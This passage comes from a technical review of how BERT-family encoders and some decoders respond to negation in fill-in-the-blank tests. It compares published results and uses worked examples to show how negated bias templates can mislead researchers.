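But a changed answer doesn't always show that the model understood the negation. The overlap for dates of birth is almost zero because the template's negated wording is rare in real text, and BERT often filled it with nonsense. A repeated answer doesn't always make the negated sentence false either, because the original answer may have been wrong. Another part of the study used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, which included 10,469 of the 34,039 Wikidata questions (31%). BERT-large repeated its top answer in about 48% of the Wikidata pairs, so many of the repeated answers must have been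 wrong. If a model wrongly gives Lausanne as someone's place of death and then also completes "did not die in" with "Lausanne", the second sentence is true, but the two sentences are still inconsistent, which is what the overlap measures.

The examples range from clear failure to success. BERT-large gave "Plato" a probability of 0.22 in "Platonism is named after [MASK]" and 0.79 in "Platonism is not named after [MASK]". In the beagle example, negation lowered the probability of "dog" only from 0.90 to 0.82. But when the sentence about who owns Lexus was negated, the prediction changed from Toyota to Ferrari, with a probability of 0.37, which makes the sentence true and a reasonable thing to say. For "The capital of X is not [MASK]", BERT shifted from cities to words such as "listed" and "known", which Kassner and Schütze count as sensible because people write such sentences.

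Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) found much the same with different sentences in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*. They built 534 pairs of sentences with and without a negation, including some that replace "with" by "without". BERT-base gave the same top answer to both sentences in 46% of pairs, ALBERT-base in 42% and RoBERTa-base in 38%.

They also wrote 187 sentences with "not", each with a list of words that should not fill the blank, such as "mom" or "woman" in "A mother is not a [MASK]". The top answer was on the list in 41% of cases for BERT, 48% for RoBERTa and 14% for ALBERT. The lists are somewhat strict, since they also include "grandmother" and "bride", and "A mother is not a bride" is a normal enough sentence.

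Kalouli and colleagues noticed that ALBERT predicted similar words whatever the sentence was about. Its low figure is therefore poor evidence that it handles "not" well. A model that only weakly associates "mother" with "woman" will rarely complete "A mother is not a ..." with "woman", even if it ignores the "not".

The same effect may explain a curious result in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* by Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022). They negated 3,360 sentences from ConceptNet and used ConceptNet to list wrong answers for each. They left out relations where a sentence and its negation can both be true, as with "Some adults are immature" and "Some adults are not immature". The figures below show how often a model's top answer was one of the listed wrong answers.

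| Model | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| ALBERT | 4.2% | 9.2% |

These rates are much lower than the overlaps, probably because the database lists only some of the wrong answers. In all three families, the large version did worse than the base version. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to give wrong answers to negated questions. These figures fit that conclusion, but they don't necessarily show that larger models respond less to "not". To complete "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", a model has to associate birds with flying, and larger models have generally learned more such associations.

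### A correct answer and a changed answer

A test of negation therefore has to separate two things: whether the completion of the negated sentence is right, and whether "not" made any difference to it. Suppose that two models give "bird" and "tree" the following invented probabilities:

| Model | "A robin is a bird" | "A robin is a tree" | "A robin is not a bird" | "A robin is not a tree" | Negated item scored as |
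|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Correct |
| Responds to "not" | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | Wrong |

The model that ignores "not" gets the negated sentence right only because it is wrong about robins. The model that responds to "not" lowers the odds of "bird" against "tree" from 900:1 to 25:1, but it gets no credit because "bird" is still more likely. Accuracy on negated sentences therefore wrongly ranks the model that ignores "not" above the one that responds to it.

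Lialin and colleagues found a case like the first row when they ran Ettinger's simple sentences on 17 models from six families. ALBERT v1-xlarge got 27.8% of the negated sentences right, against 0% for BERT. But it completed both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a" with "vegetable", and adding "not" changed its top prediction for only one noun out of 18 (5.5%). For RoBERTa-large, adding "not" changed the top prediction for six nouns (33%). Lialin and colleagues conclude that a model might be able to learn sensitivity to negation by predicting hidden words.

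Simple arithmetic on the published scores shows how much of a model's accuracy comes from responding to "not". Let *A* be the share of affirmed sentences in which the true word beats the false one, and *N* the same share for negated sentences. A model that ignores "not" gets a negated sentence right exactly when it gets the affirmed one wrong, so its *A* and *N* add up to 100%. Any departure from 100% comes from sentences in which "not" changed the winner:

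$$A + N - 1 = R - W$$

Here *R* is the share of pairs in which the winner was right for both sentences, and *W* the share in which it was wrong for both. For four of the results in *Life after BERT*, this gives:

| Model | Affirmed (*A*) | Negated (*N*) | *R* − *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| ALBERT v1-xlarge | 61.1% | 27.8% | −11.1 points |
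| ALBERT v1-xxlarge | 88.9% | 16.7% | +5.6 points |

RoBERTa's 33.3% on negated sentences is therefore what we would expect from a model that never responded to "not" but was wrong about a third of the nouns. All the ALBERT versions lie between −11.1 and +5.6 points, or from two nouns too few to one too many. No masked language model in the study shows a clear gain from "not" on these sentences. RoBERTa-large did change six predictions, but these concern the top word in the whole vocabulary, and the scores don't show that the changes went in the right direction.

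The two-word scores for RoBERTa and ALBERT may also be unreliable. RoBERTa-large had the right category among its top five completions for 94.4% of the affirmed nouns, yet the wrong category supposedly beat it for a third of them. Both results could be true only if words like "tree" often ranked above "bird" for "A robin is a [MASK]". The gap is wider in the common-sense test, where the expected word was in RoBERTa-large's top five 82.4% of the time but beat two unsuitable words only 29.4% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. One possible cause is that these models' vocabularies have separate items for a word with and without a space before it, and a program that looks up the wrong item gets a meaningless probability. BERT's vocabulary doesn't work this way, and its scores don't conflict like this.

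The two measures can differ widely in newer decoders. Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in only 45–58% of the negated prompts. But in 95–98% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds between the two answers in the right direction. The same arithmetic gives these models an *R* − *W* of between 41 and 51 points. BERT's was far lower, at zero, although the comparison is loose because Ettinger's sentences were different.

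### What happened when the test grew

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) enlarged Ettinger's set of 18 sentence pairs in two ways. The researchers filled a template with nouns from a 1969 list of categories to make 770 pairs. They made another 750 by prompting GPT-3 with four example pairs at a time and discarding 87.5% of its output, mostly duplicates. They then tested 22 models on both sets.

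Accuracy on the affirmed sentences fell sharply. BERT-large had the expected category in its top five for all 18 of the original nouns, but for only 65.1% of the template set and 53.8% of the GPT-3 set. The new items may be part of the reason, since some have more than one correct answer, such as "animal" for a robin. Two people who completed a sample of 100 sentences from each set with one word gave the expected word only 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set.

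Sensitivity, however, mostly rose. Shivagunde and colleagues define it as the percentage of pairs in which the top completion changes when "not" is added.

| Model | Original 18 pairs | 770 template pairs | 750 GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| BERT-large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| DistilBERT | 27.8% | 44.7% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 66.7% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
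| RoBERTa-large | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |
| ALBERT v1-xlarge | 55.6% | 77.0% | 62.5% |

They suggest that the small test sets had skewed earlier findings. This is convincing for how often BERT's top answer changes. BERT-base changed its top answer in 53.5% of the template pairs, and the overlaps reported by Kassner and Schütze and by Kalouli and colleagues imply 53% and 54%. The rate is therefore about half in three sets of sentences from different sources, and the 16.7% from the original 18 pairs looks like the outlier.

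The larger sets don't show whether BERT's answer changes *correctly*, because the definition of sensitivity counts any change. BERT-large's top completion is "bird" for "A robin is a [MASK]" and "robin" for "A robin is not a [MASK]", so this pair counts as sensitive, although "A robin is not a robin" is false. Shivagunde and colleagues scored accuracy only on affirmed sentences and did not repeat the comparison in which BERT got 0%. The 0% result is still based on 18 nouns, and nothing in the larger study contradicts it.

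The two papers also report different results for the same 18 pairs. RoBERTa-large changed its top answer in 33% of them according to *Life after BERT* and in 50.0% according to the later paper, a difference of three nouns. For ALBERT v1-xlarge, the figures are 5.5% and 55.6%, or one noun and ten. The digits are similar enough to suggest a misprint in one of the papers, but the later paper doesn't mention the difference. The conclusion that this ALBERT model barely responds to "not" is therefore uncertain. The general point about wrong guesses still holds, because a model that calls an ant a vegetable can still be credited with a true negated sentence.

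Small differences in the input could also explain some of the discrepancies. Kalouli and colleagues found that even an extra space between words could change RoBERTa's probabilities, and sometimes its predictions. With only 18 pairs, a handful of changed predictions can move a percentage by 20 points or more.

### Newer encoders

No published cloze test of negation appears to cover ModernBERT, NeoBERT or EuroBERT, three encoders released since late 2024. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports results on MTEB, which tests a model's text representations on tasks such as search, after further training for that purpose. Recent work on negation has also kept to older encoders. In 2026, Tan and Blanco tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on question answering and similar tasks rather than on filling in blanks.

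NeoBERT is also trained to predict hidden words, but on much more text than BERT, so the results for the older models don't reliably show how the newer encoders would complete "A robin is not a [MASK]".

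## Tests in which the text itself rules out an answer

Factual tests have two weaknesses. "Not" can only matter if the model has learned what a robin is, and adding "not" makes thousands of completions acceptable. Both problems go away if the text supplies the fact. After "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw", the sentence "She likes to [MASK]" can end in almost any verb except "draw", so the test requires no world knowledge and has exactly one wrong answer. If the text says that Jessica does like to draw, "draw" becomes a natural completion, so "not" alone determines whether the model may repeat the verb.

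### Verbs chosen separately for each model

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) doubted that the factual tests measured negation, so they built a test of this kind in *Context Matters*. An isolated sentence such as "Birds cannot fly" does not show whether the writer means flightless birds, but a preceding sentence can.

They wrote 43 templates and filled each with 100 first names and 91 professions, for 9,100 sentences per template. They took the verbs from the model's own predictions. For example, they gave RoBERTa-large the prompt "Jessica is a printer and she likes to [MASK]". Its top three completions were "draw" (0.21), "write" (0.16) and "travel" (0.15), so "draw" went into the test sentence. Using the top completion makes the test hardest, because the model tends to produce "draw" for Jessica anyway. They also ran the test with the verbs ranked 50th, 100th and 200th.

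In the affirmed texts, Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible". Gubelmann and Handschuh deliberately avoided "like to" there because it appears in both the negated first sentence and the final sentence. A model that merely copied the verb after "like to" would therefore repeat it more often after the negated sentence, which is the opposite of what a model sensitive to negation should do.

The best results came from RoBERTa-large after further training on over 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a negation and a word such as "but". It repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated texts and 52% of the affirmed ones. In the negated texts, the rate was almost 14% when the verb was the model's top prediction and under 3% when it ranked lower. For BERT-large after the same extra training, the corresponding rates were almost 40% and about 2%.

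They also tried to mislead the models by adding text in between, such as "Many people, but not Jessica, like to draw". The retrained RoBERTa-large made the mistake in at most 12% of cases, except after an irrelevant remark about the weather, when the rate was 30%. In a third experiment, the second sentence was about a different person, Cleopatra, who may well like to draw. Here the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so their low rates in the first experiment can't come from a general avoidance of verbs near "not".

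Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that all but two of their models are clearly sensitive to negation, and that the best one understands it. The exceptions were DistilBERT and the released version of XLNet, a 2019 model related to BERT. XLNet often filled the blank with a closing bracket, which avoids repeating the forbidden verb, so a low repetition rate does not always mean that a model handles negation well. The main figures also come from a model with extra training on negation, not from RoBERTa-large as released.

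### The effect of "really" and "does"

In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) reran part of the experiment on the released versions of RoBERTa-large and BERT-large. They always used the model's first-choice verb and left out "however" and "so", which reveal how the two sentences are related. The table shows how often each model repeated the verb.

| Second sentence | RoBERTa-large, affirmed | RoBERTa-large, negated | BERT-large, affirmed | BERT-large, negated |
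|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to | 44.2% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| She does like to | 31.8% | 25.1% | 91.8% | 58.3% |
| She really likes to | 94.1% | 25.3% | 99.6% | 73.6% |
| She really does like to | 99.8% | 55.9% | 100% | 96.3% |

Both models repeated the verb less often after a negated sentence in all four versions. But "really" and "does" together raised BERT-large's error rate from 3.3% to 96.3%, although neither word is a negation. A researcher who tried only one wording could therefore conclude that BERT-large was nearly perfect or that it ignored "not", depending on the wording.

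Kletz and colleagues also object that the affirmed and negated texts are not minimal pairs, since one has "tries to" and the other "doesn't like to". A difference in the model's predictions could come from the change of verb rather than the negation.

Their third objection is that the earlier method can count an answer as correct even when it doesn't show that the model handled the negation. One text describes Maria, a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, and the model completed it with "teach". When the text said that Maria didn't like to pad, the model gave "follow". The earlier method counts "follow" as a correct response to the negation, but the model hadn't repeated "pad" in the affirmed text either. Similarly, in the factual tests, a model that classifies an ant as a vegetable gets credit for a true negated sentence.

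### Four combinations and a control

Kletz and colleagues' own test uses one fixed wording and changes only the negation. It includes an item for a model only if the model repeats the verb when both sentences are affirmative. For example, BERT-base and BERT-large both completed "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]" with "smoke", while RoBERTa-base gave "dance" and RoBERTa-large gave "chat", so the item was used only for the two BERT models. For each name and profession, Kletz and colleagues kept up to 20 verbs that passed. This left about 108,000 items for RoBERTa-large and over 360,000 for each of the other models.

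Each item then appears in four further versions:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Repeating "smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She isn't happy to [MASK]. | Forbidden |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She is happy to [MASK]. | Forbidden |
| Jessica is a dancer who doesn't like to smoke. | She isn't happy to [MASK]. | Natural |
| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is very happy to [MASK]. | Natural |

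The score for each version is the drop:

$$\text{drop} = 100 - \text{percentage of items in which the model repeats the verb}$$

Each item is scored yes or no. For example, an item counts as a repetition if BERT-large completes the first version with "smoke", but not if it gives "talk". Suppose it repeats 11 of the 20 verbs for Jessica the dancer, a repetition rate of 55%. The starting point is always 100% because of how the researchers selected the items, so the drop is 45 percentage points. An ideal model would have a drop of 100 points in the two forbidden versions and a small drop in the other two.

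The researchers included the version with "very" because any change of wording may cause a drop. They chose each item because the verb ranked first in one exact sentence. In some items its lead must have been small, so even a harmless extra word could push it into second place.

### How the four models did

| Version | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, isn't happy (forbidden) | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
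| Doesn't like, is happy (forbidden) | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Doesn't like, isn't happy (natural) | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| Likes, is very happy (natural) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base fails this test, much as it did Ettinger's negated sentences, where it scored 0%. It repeated the forbidden verb in more than 96% of items, and "very" changed its answer far more often than "not" did. BERT-large's 44.7 for "not" looks better, but it is only slightly above the model's 42.9 for "very". BERT-large still repeated the forbidden verb in more than four items out of five, for example by filling in "smoke" as what Jessica is happy to do when the text says she doesn't like to smoke.

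BERT mostly fails these tests even though the first sentence provides the context, which suggests that lack of context doesn't fully explain its failures on factual sentences.

The figures for RoBERTa-base are uncertain because the paper's table gives the numbers above, but its discussion gives drops of 20.7 and 46.7 in the forbidden versions and 21.3 with "very". In both sets of figures, a negated second sentence has about the same effect as "very", and only a negated first sentence has a clearly larger effect.

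RoBERTa-large is the only model with drops above 50 in both forbidden versions. Kletz and colleagues describe its control drops as small, but 43.5 is fairly large. A better argument for RoBERTa-large is that its drop with two negations is smaller than with either one alone. If each "not" merely disturbed the prediction, two would cause the largest drop. The second "not" partly restores the prediction of the repeated verb, as it should.

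Kletz and colleagues then checked whether the drops depend on who dislikes the activity. They replaced the pronoun with a name, either repeating the one in the first sentence or using a different one. With a negated first sentence and an affirmed second one, RoBERTa-large's drop was 64.1 for the same name, 1.9 for a different name of the same gender and 10.8 for a name of the other gender. A reader would make the same distinction, since Judith can dislike drinking without Janet disliking it. BERT-large's drop hardly depended on the name, at 5.8 for the same person and about 6 for different people. RoBERTa-base's drop shrank from 66.9 with a pronoun to 12.6 with a repeated name. The model may have treated the two mentions as different people, or its earlier success may have depended on the wording.

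No model comes close to a drop of 100. The test sentences may explain part of the shortfall. "Happy to" often means "willing to", and a person who doesn't like to drive can be happy to drive when a friend needs a lift. Kletz and colleagues treat the repeated verb as impossible in such a text but did not check this with human readers. Still, this ambiguity can hardly explain BERT-base's 98.8% repetition rate, and it should affect all four models alike.

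Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) review both kinds of test in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM* and attribute the two-sentence studies' more favourable conclusion to the larger models, which adjusted their predictions. The 2024 figures firmly support that conclusion for only one of the four models.

### Moving "not" instead of adding it

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, applied the same principle to decoders. If Michael didn't bake a cake, the text shouldn't go on to describe it. They compared continuations about the cake, such as "and it was the best thing at the picnic", with a neutral one, "and it's not a big deal". In almost every item, GPT-2 and GPT-3 favoured the continuation about the cake more after the affirmed sentence than after the negated one.

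A model could pass the first experiment just by learning that remarks like "it's not a big deal" tend to follow negated clauses. In a second experiment, Schuster and Linzen therefore put an affirmed and a negated noun into every text, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence could be about the dog or the cat. Since every text contains a negation, the model has to use the negation's position, not just its presence. They also swapped the two nouns and the order of the clauses, which made four versions of each text.

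Human participants chose the expected continuation almost every time. The models usually did better than chance, but their scores were much lower when an item counted as correct only if all four versions were correct. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four versions for 52.3% of items, regardless of what John owned, and GPT-3 did so for 7%. These figures also cover three other constructions, such as "managed to" against "failed to". When Schuster and Linzen let GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 continue the texts freely, more than 20% of the continuations referred back to the thing that didn't exist.

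### What a partial drop means for one prompt

The stricter count, which requires the model to avoid the forbidden verb in both versions of an item, matters to anyone relying on a single completion. RoBERTa-large avoided the verb in 64.7% of items in one version and 82.8% in the other, so it avoided the verb in both versions for between 47.5% and 64.7% of items. It therefore failed at least once on between 35.3% and 52.5% of items.

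A single completion doesn't show whether the negation caused the change. If RoBERTa-large completes "She isn't happy to [MASK]" with "dance", the negation may have displaced "smoke", but a change of wording could have done so too. "Very" changed the answer in 26% of its items, so perhaps only about 39 points of the 64.7-point drop are due to the negation. Like the top-answer measures in the factual tests, the drop records only whether the verb loses first place, not how far its probability falls.

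The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Gubelmann and Handschuh's models repeated a forbidden verb most often when they had already given it the highest probability. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in six open-weight decoders, which repeated an answer under negation more often when they had been more confident in it. Like the drop, their measure counts only items on which the model gave the expected answer without "not". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer on 52% of those items and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 40%. A model that has learned a strong stereotype is also confident in the stereotyped answer, so bias prompts may be among the harder cases.

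A good drop on the two-sentence test may also fail to carry over to bias prompts. In that test, the forbidden verb is in the text, and the model has to avoid copying it. "[MASK] is not a nurse" contains no group word to copy, so if the model gives "she", the word comes from associations learned in training, as "bird" does after "A robin is not a". RoBERTa-large has the best drops of the four models, yet its scores on the robin sentences, which may be unreliable, were those of a model that ignores "not". It is therefore reasonable to check for a large drop before using a model in a bias probe, but a model can pass this check and still give the stereotyped completion regardless of "not".

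## Tests in which the blank is the negation word

In the tests so far, the researcher wrote "not" into the sentence and the model filled a blank somewhere else. Other tests put the blank where "not" could go. These seem to show more directly whether a model denies something, because "Women are [MASK] engineers" reads like a statement of opinion when the model fills the blank with "not". Whether it is fair to read it that way depends on what leads a model to choose "not".

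### "Not" or "really"

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, built eight reasoning tests for BERT and RoBERTa. One uses sentences such as "It was [MASK] hot, it was really cold" and compares only two completions, "not" and "really". Here "not" is correct because hot and cold are opposites. In "It was [MASK] a fracture, it was really a break", "really" is correct because the nouns mean much the same.

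The word pairs come from ConceptNet and from WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms and antonyms. The test has 500 sentences, half with synonyms and half with antonyms, so guessing scores 50%. Human accuracy was 90%, based on the answers of two of the researchers. Lialin and colleagues later ran the same test on 29 models from eight families. The table shows the accuracy of the masked language models without further training.

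| Model | Talmor and colleagues | Lialin and colleagues | Extra use of "not" with antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 75% | 74.4% | 49 points |
| ALBERT v1-xxlarge | | 66.4% | 33 points |
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 57% | 57.2% | 14 points |
| RoBERTa-base | 57% | | 14 points |
| BERT-base | 52% | 53.8% | 8 points |
| ALBERT v1-base | | 52.6% | 5 points |
| BERT-large | 51% | 51.0% | 2 points |
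| DistilBERT | | 50.8% | 2 points |
| ALBERT v1-xlarge | | 44.6% | −11 points |

The whole-word version of BERT-large learned from text in which the program hid complete words instead of word pieces.

The last column follows from the accuracy. Let *h* be the share of antonym sentences in which "not" beats "really", and *f* the same share for synonym sentences. Since the two halves are equal in size,

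$$A = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h - f = 2A - 1$$

The score depends only on the difference between *h* and *f*, so a model that always prefers "not", with both at 100%, scores 50%. BERT-large's 51% means it preferred "not" about as often when the two words meant the same as when they were opposites. The difference between *h* and *f* was about 49 points for RoBERTa-large and 80 for people.

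With 500 sentences, random guessing would usually score between about 45.6% and 54.4%. BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT and the smallest ALBERT all score in this range, so there is no good evidence that the relation between the two words affected their choice. RoBERTa-large clearly does better, and it was also the best of the four models in the two-sentence tests.

The sentence frame may make the task harder than necessary. People often correct somebody with "It was not X, it was really Y", which sounds natural even when X and Y are close in meaning, as in "It was not a fracture, it was really a break". A model could therefore favour "not" because of the frame. However, Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings for each test and kept the one with the highest average accuracy, so other wordings would probably have given lower scores.

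They also trained the models' final prediction layers on up to 4,000 further examples. RoBERTa-large reached 91% and BERT-large 82%. But a simple network that used only GloVe vectors, an older kind of fixed word representation, reached 80% without any training on hidden words. BERT's improvement is therefore weak evidence of what it had learned from that training.

Lialin and colleagues conclude that this kind of negation is hard to learn by predicting words. That seems right, but RoBERTa-large learned a good deal of it that way. The amount of training text alone doesn't easily explain its lead, because BART-large, which reads damaged text and writes out a repaired version, learned from the same text and scored only 53.8%.

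GPT-2's results also varied with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked whether two sentences were synonyms, the smallest GPT-2 rose from 53.3% to 59.6%, while the largest fell from 60.6% to 48.4%. Because wording matters this much, a single sentence in which a model prefers "not" is weak evidence of anything.

### "Never" and "always"

Another oLMpics test is closer to a bias template, because it concerns what is usually true of a group. Its sentences look like "A chicken [MASK] has horns", and the candidates are "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". Crowdworkers supplied the correct answers. Random guessing would score 20%, and always answering "sometimes" would score about 35%.

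The released models scored between 10% and 22%. RoBERTa-large, which did best on antonyms, got 14%. Among the 29 models that Lialin and colleagues tested, the highest score was 37.9%, while always giving the most common answer would score 36.1%.

The models that Talmor and colleagues tested could not pick the right adverb for a sentence about chickens and horns. Talmor and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a rhinoceros never has fur. RoBERTa-large also completed "Cats usually drink [MASK]" with "coffee". These results are a reason not to read "never" or "often" in the blank of "Women are [MASK] engineers" as the model's estimate of how many women are engineers.

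### Words that need a negation

BERT does much better when grammar alone decides whether a negation belongs in the sentence. English words such as "any" and "ever", called negative polarity items, normally need a negation nearby, though questions, "if" clauses and words like "only" also permit them. For example, "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is grammatical, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not.

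*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* used about 136,000 generated sentences to test BERT-large on nine constructions that permit "any" or "ever". When the researchers hid that word and had BERT choose between it and a replacement, BERT preferred the correct one in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the construction. Accuracy varied more when they hid the word that permits "any". It was especially high for ordinary negation, "if" clauses and "only", and low for superlatives and for quantifiers such as "every".

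Some of the sentences were unclear to people too. Native speakers rated a sample of 500 of them, and their judgements matched the intended ones 82.8% of the time.

So BERT-large has learned that "not" tends to go with "any", although "not" has little effect on its choice between "hot" and "cold". This makes sense given how the model learned, because "any" is a reliable clue to a hidden "not". Using that clue lowers the training loss directly and doesn't require understanding what the sentence denies.

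The researchers also trained small classifiers on BERT's internal representations. These detected almost perfectly whether a sentence contained a word that permits "any", but were less consistent at detecting whether "any" was in the part of the sentence that this word governs. For example, "Any cookies haven't been eaten" contains a negation, but "any" is outside the part it governs. A baseline that ignored word order was also nearly perfect at detecting the permitting word, so BERT could have succeeded at this by learning which words occur together.

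In a bias template such as "Women are [MASK] any good at chess", the word "any" calls for a negation. A model that has learned English grammar will rank "not" high, and will do the same for "Men are [MASK] any good at chess". The high probability comes from "any", not from a belief about women or men.

### Why "not" can rank first without being a denial

No published bias study appears to fill a blank with "not" or "irrelevant" and compare the result across social groups. Bias templates that include negation normally put it in the fixed text. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of bias measures, lists templates such as "X never likes to [MASK]" and "X is unhappy in their [MASK]". *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (Li, Khot and colleagues, 2020) also negates the fixed text and compares the people who could be the answer. What follows therefore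 relies on the tests above and on how the probabilities work.

Grammar limits which words can fill a blank. The blank in "Race is [MASK] relevant" can take an adverb, and "not" is one of the most common words in that position. The blank in "Race is [MASK] to the decision" needs an adjective or something like it, such as "related", "central" or "irrelevant". "Not" does not fit there, because "Race is not to the decision" is ungrammatical.

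Here are some invented probabilities for the two blanks:

| Blank | Completions that deny a connection | Completions that affirm one | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race is [MASK] relevant | not 0.30, never 0.03, hardly 0.02 | also 0.16, still 0.12, very 0.10, always 0.08, highly 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Race is [MASK] to the decision | irrelevant 0.14, unrelated 0.07, immaterial 0.02 | related 0.22, relevant 0.18, central 0.10, important 0.08 | 0.19 |

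"Not" ranks first in the first blank, with almost twice the probability of the next word. But completions that affirm a connection have a total probability of 0.52, compared with 0.35 for those that deny one. "Not" still ranks first because it has nearly all the probability of denial, while the probability of affirmation is spread over five words.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem for multiple-choice questions. Different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", share a limited amount of probability, so the most probable answer may not be the best one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of competition. For each answer choice ℓ, let *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the set of words with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Then

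$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

where *x* is the sentence with the blank. Suppose a researcher compares only "not" and "very" in the first blank. If we treat all the words on the same side as equivalent, the competition is (0.35 − 0.30) + (0.52 − 0.10) = 0.47. The same paper points out that competition cannot change the winner if the probability outside the answer choices is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here the outside probability is 0.60 and the gap is 0.20, so the comparison isn't safe. Adding up each side does in fact reverse it.

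Adding up the words still doesn't make the two blanks comparable. People usually affirm that race is relevant by writing "Race is relevant", with no adverb. The second blank allows this because "relevant" fits there, but the first doesn't because a blank must hold a vocabulary item. So a fall from 0.30 for "not" to 0.14 for "irrelevant" doesn't indicate a weaker denial of the connection in the second sentence, even though "Race is not relevant to the decision" and "Race is irrelevant to the decision" can mean the same thing.

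Counts from real text suggest that negation is concentrated in fewer words when a separate word expresses it. Tan and Blanco collected Wikipedia sentences containing negations and sorted them by type. "Not" made up 41.8% of the negations consisting of one separate word, while "unable", the most common word with a negation inside it, made up only 10.3% of its type. The three most common words accounted for 65% of the first type and 24% of the second.

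### A worked comparison between groups

A researcher can avoid the difference between blanks by using the same one for every group. Suppose a model gives "not" a probability of 0.30 in "Women are [MASK] engineers", and that "not" is the top completion. On its own, this looks like a strong denial that women are engineers. Now suppose it gives "not" 0.28 in "Men are [MASK] engineers". Again, the numbers are invented. The log probability ratio is

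$$\log \frac{0.30}{0.28} = 0.07$$

This is close to zero, so the model barely distinguishes the two groups. If "not" had a probability of 0.30 for women and 0.03 for men, the log ratio would be 2.30.

Masking the group as well shows how much of the 0.30 depends on naming women. If "not" has a probability of 0.29 at the second blank of "[MASK] are [MASK] engineers", then naming women raises it only to 0.30, an increase of about 3%, so nearly all of the supposed denial is present even when the sentence names no group.

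A gap as small as 0.02 may also depend on trivial features of the prompt. Lialin and colleagues found that adding a full stop changed accuracy by more than 10 points in 6% of the model and test combinations they tried. A researcher would need to see the same difference across many wordings before treating it as a finding about women and men. Comparing "not" with a chosen alternative at the same blank, as the Fill-Mask Association Test does, also helps.

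### How "irrelevant" creates a double negative

Double negatives create a different problem. If a model fills "Race is not [MASK] here" with "irrelevant", the finished sentence means that race matters.

The model may have produced "irrelevant" only because it associates the word with this kind of sentence. The next table gives invented probabilities for a model that ignores "not" and a model that responds to it.

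| Model | Sentence | "irrelevant" | "important" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | Race is [MASK] here | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ignores "not" | Race is not [MASK] here | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Responds to "not" | Race is [MASK] here | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Responds to "not" | Race is not [MASK] here | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Both models complete the affirmative sentence as "Race is irrelevant here". The model that responds to "not" completes the negated sentence as "Race is not important here", which is consistent. The model that ignores "not" completes it as "Race is not irrelevant here", which contradicts its first answer.

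Someone who tried only the negated prompt might see "irrelevant" in the completion list and conclude that the model treats race as unimportant. If they read the whole sentence instead, they might conclude that the model treats race as important. The model's scores support neither conclusion, since it would have predicted the same word without "not".

Negated bias prompts are most likely to mislead with models like BERT, which repeated its top answer in nearly half of the negated factual questions. The tests of Zhou and colleagues suggest that recent decoders have this problem less often, but it can still occur.

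Whether a model can fall into the trap also depends on its tokenizer. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, ran several tokenizers on a list of 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or ending. BERT's tokenizer made the prefix or ending a separate piece in 51.6% of the words, RoBERTa's in 61.4% and ALBERT's in 73.7%. A split word cannot fill a single blank, so at least half of the listed words are unavailable to BERT as completions, and more are unavailable to RoBERTa and ALBERT. The list includes many rare words, such as "abactinal", so the share of split words is probably smaller among everyday words.

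The same template can thus produce a double negative in one model and not in another, simply because only one model's vocabulary contains the negative word as a single token. The other model assigns the probability to other words, so it appears to avoid the contradiction.

### Do models recognise negation inside a word?

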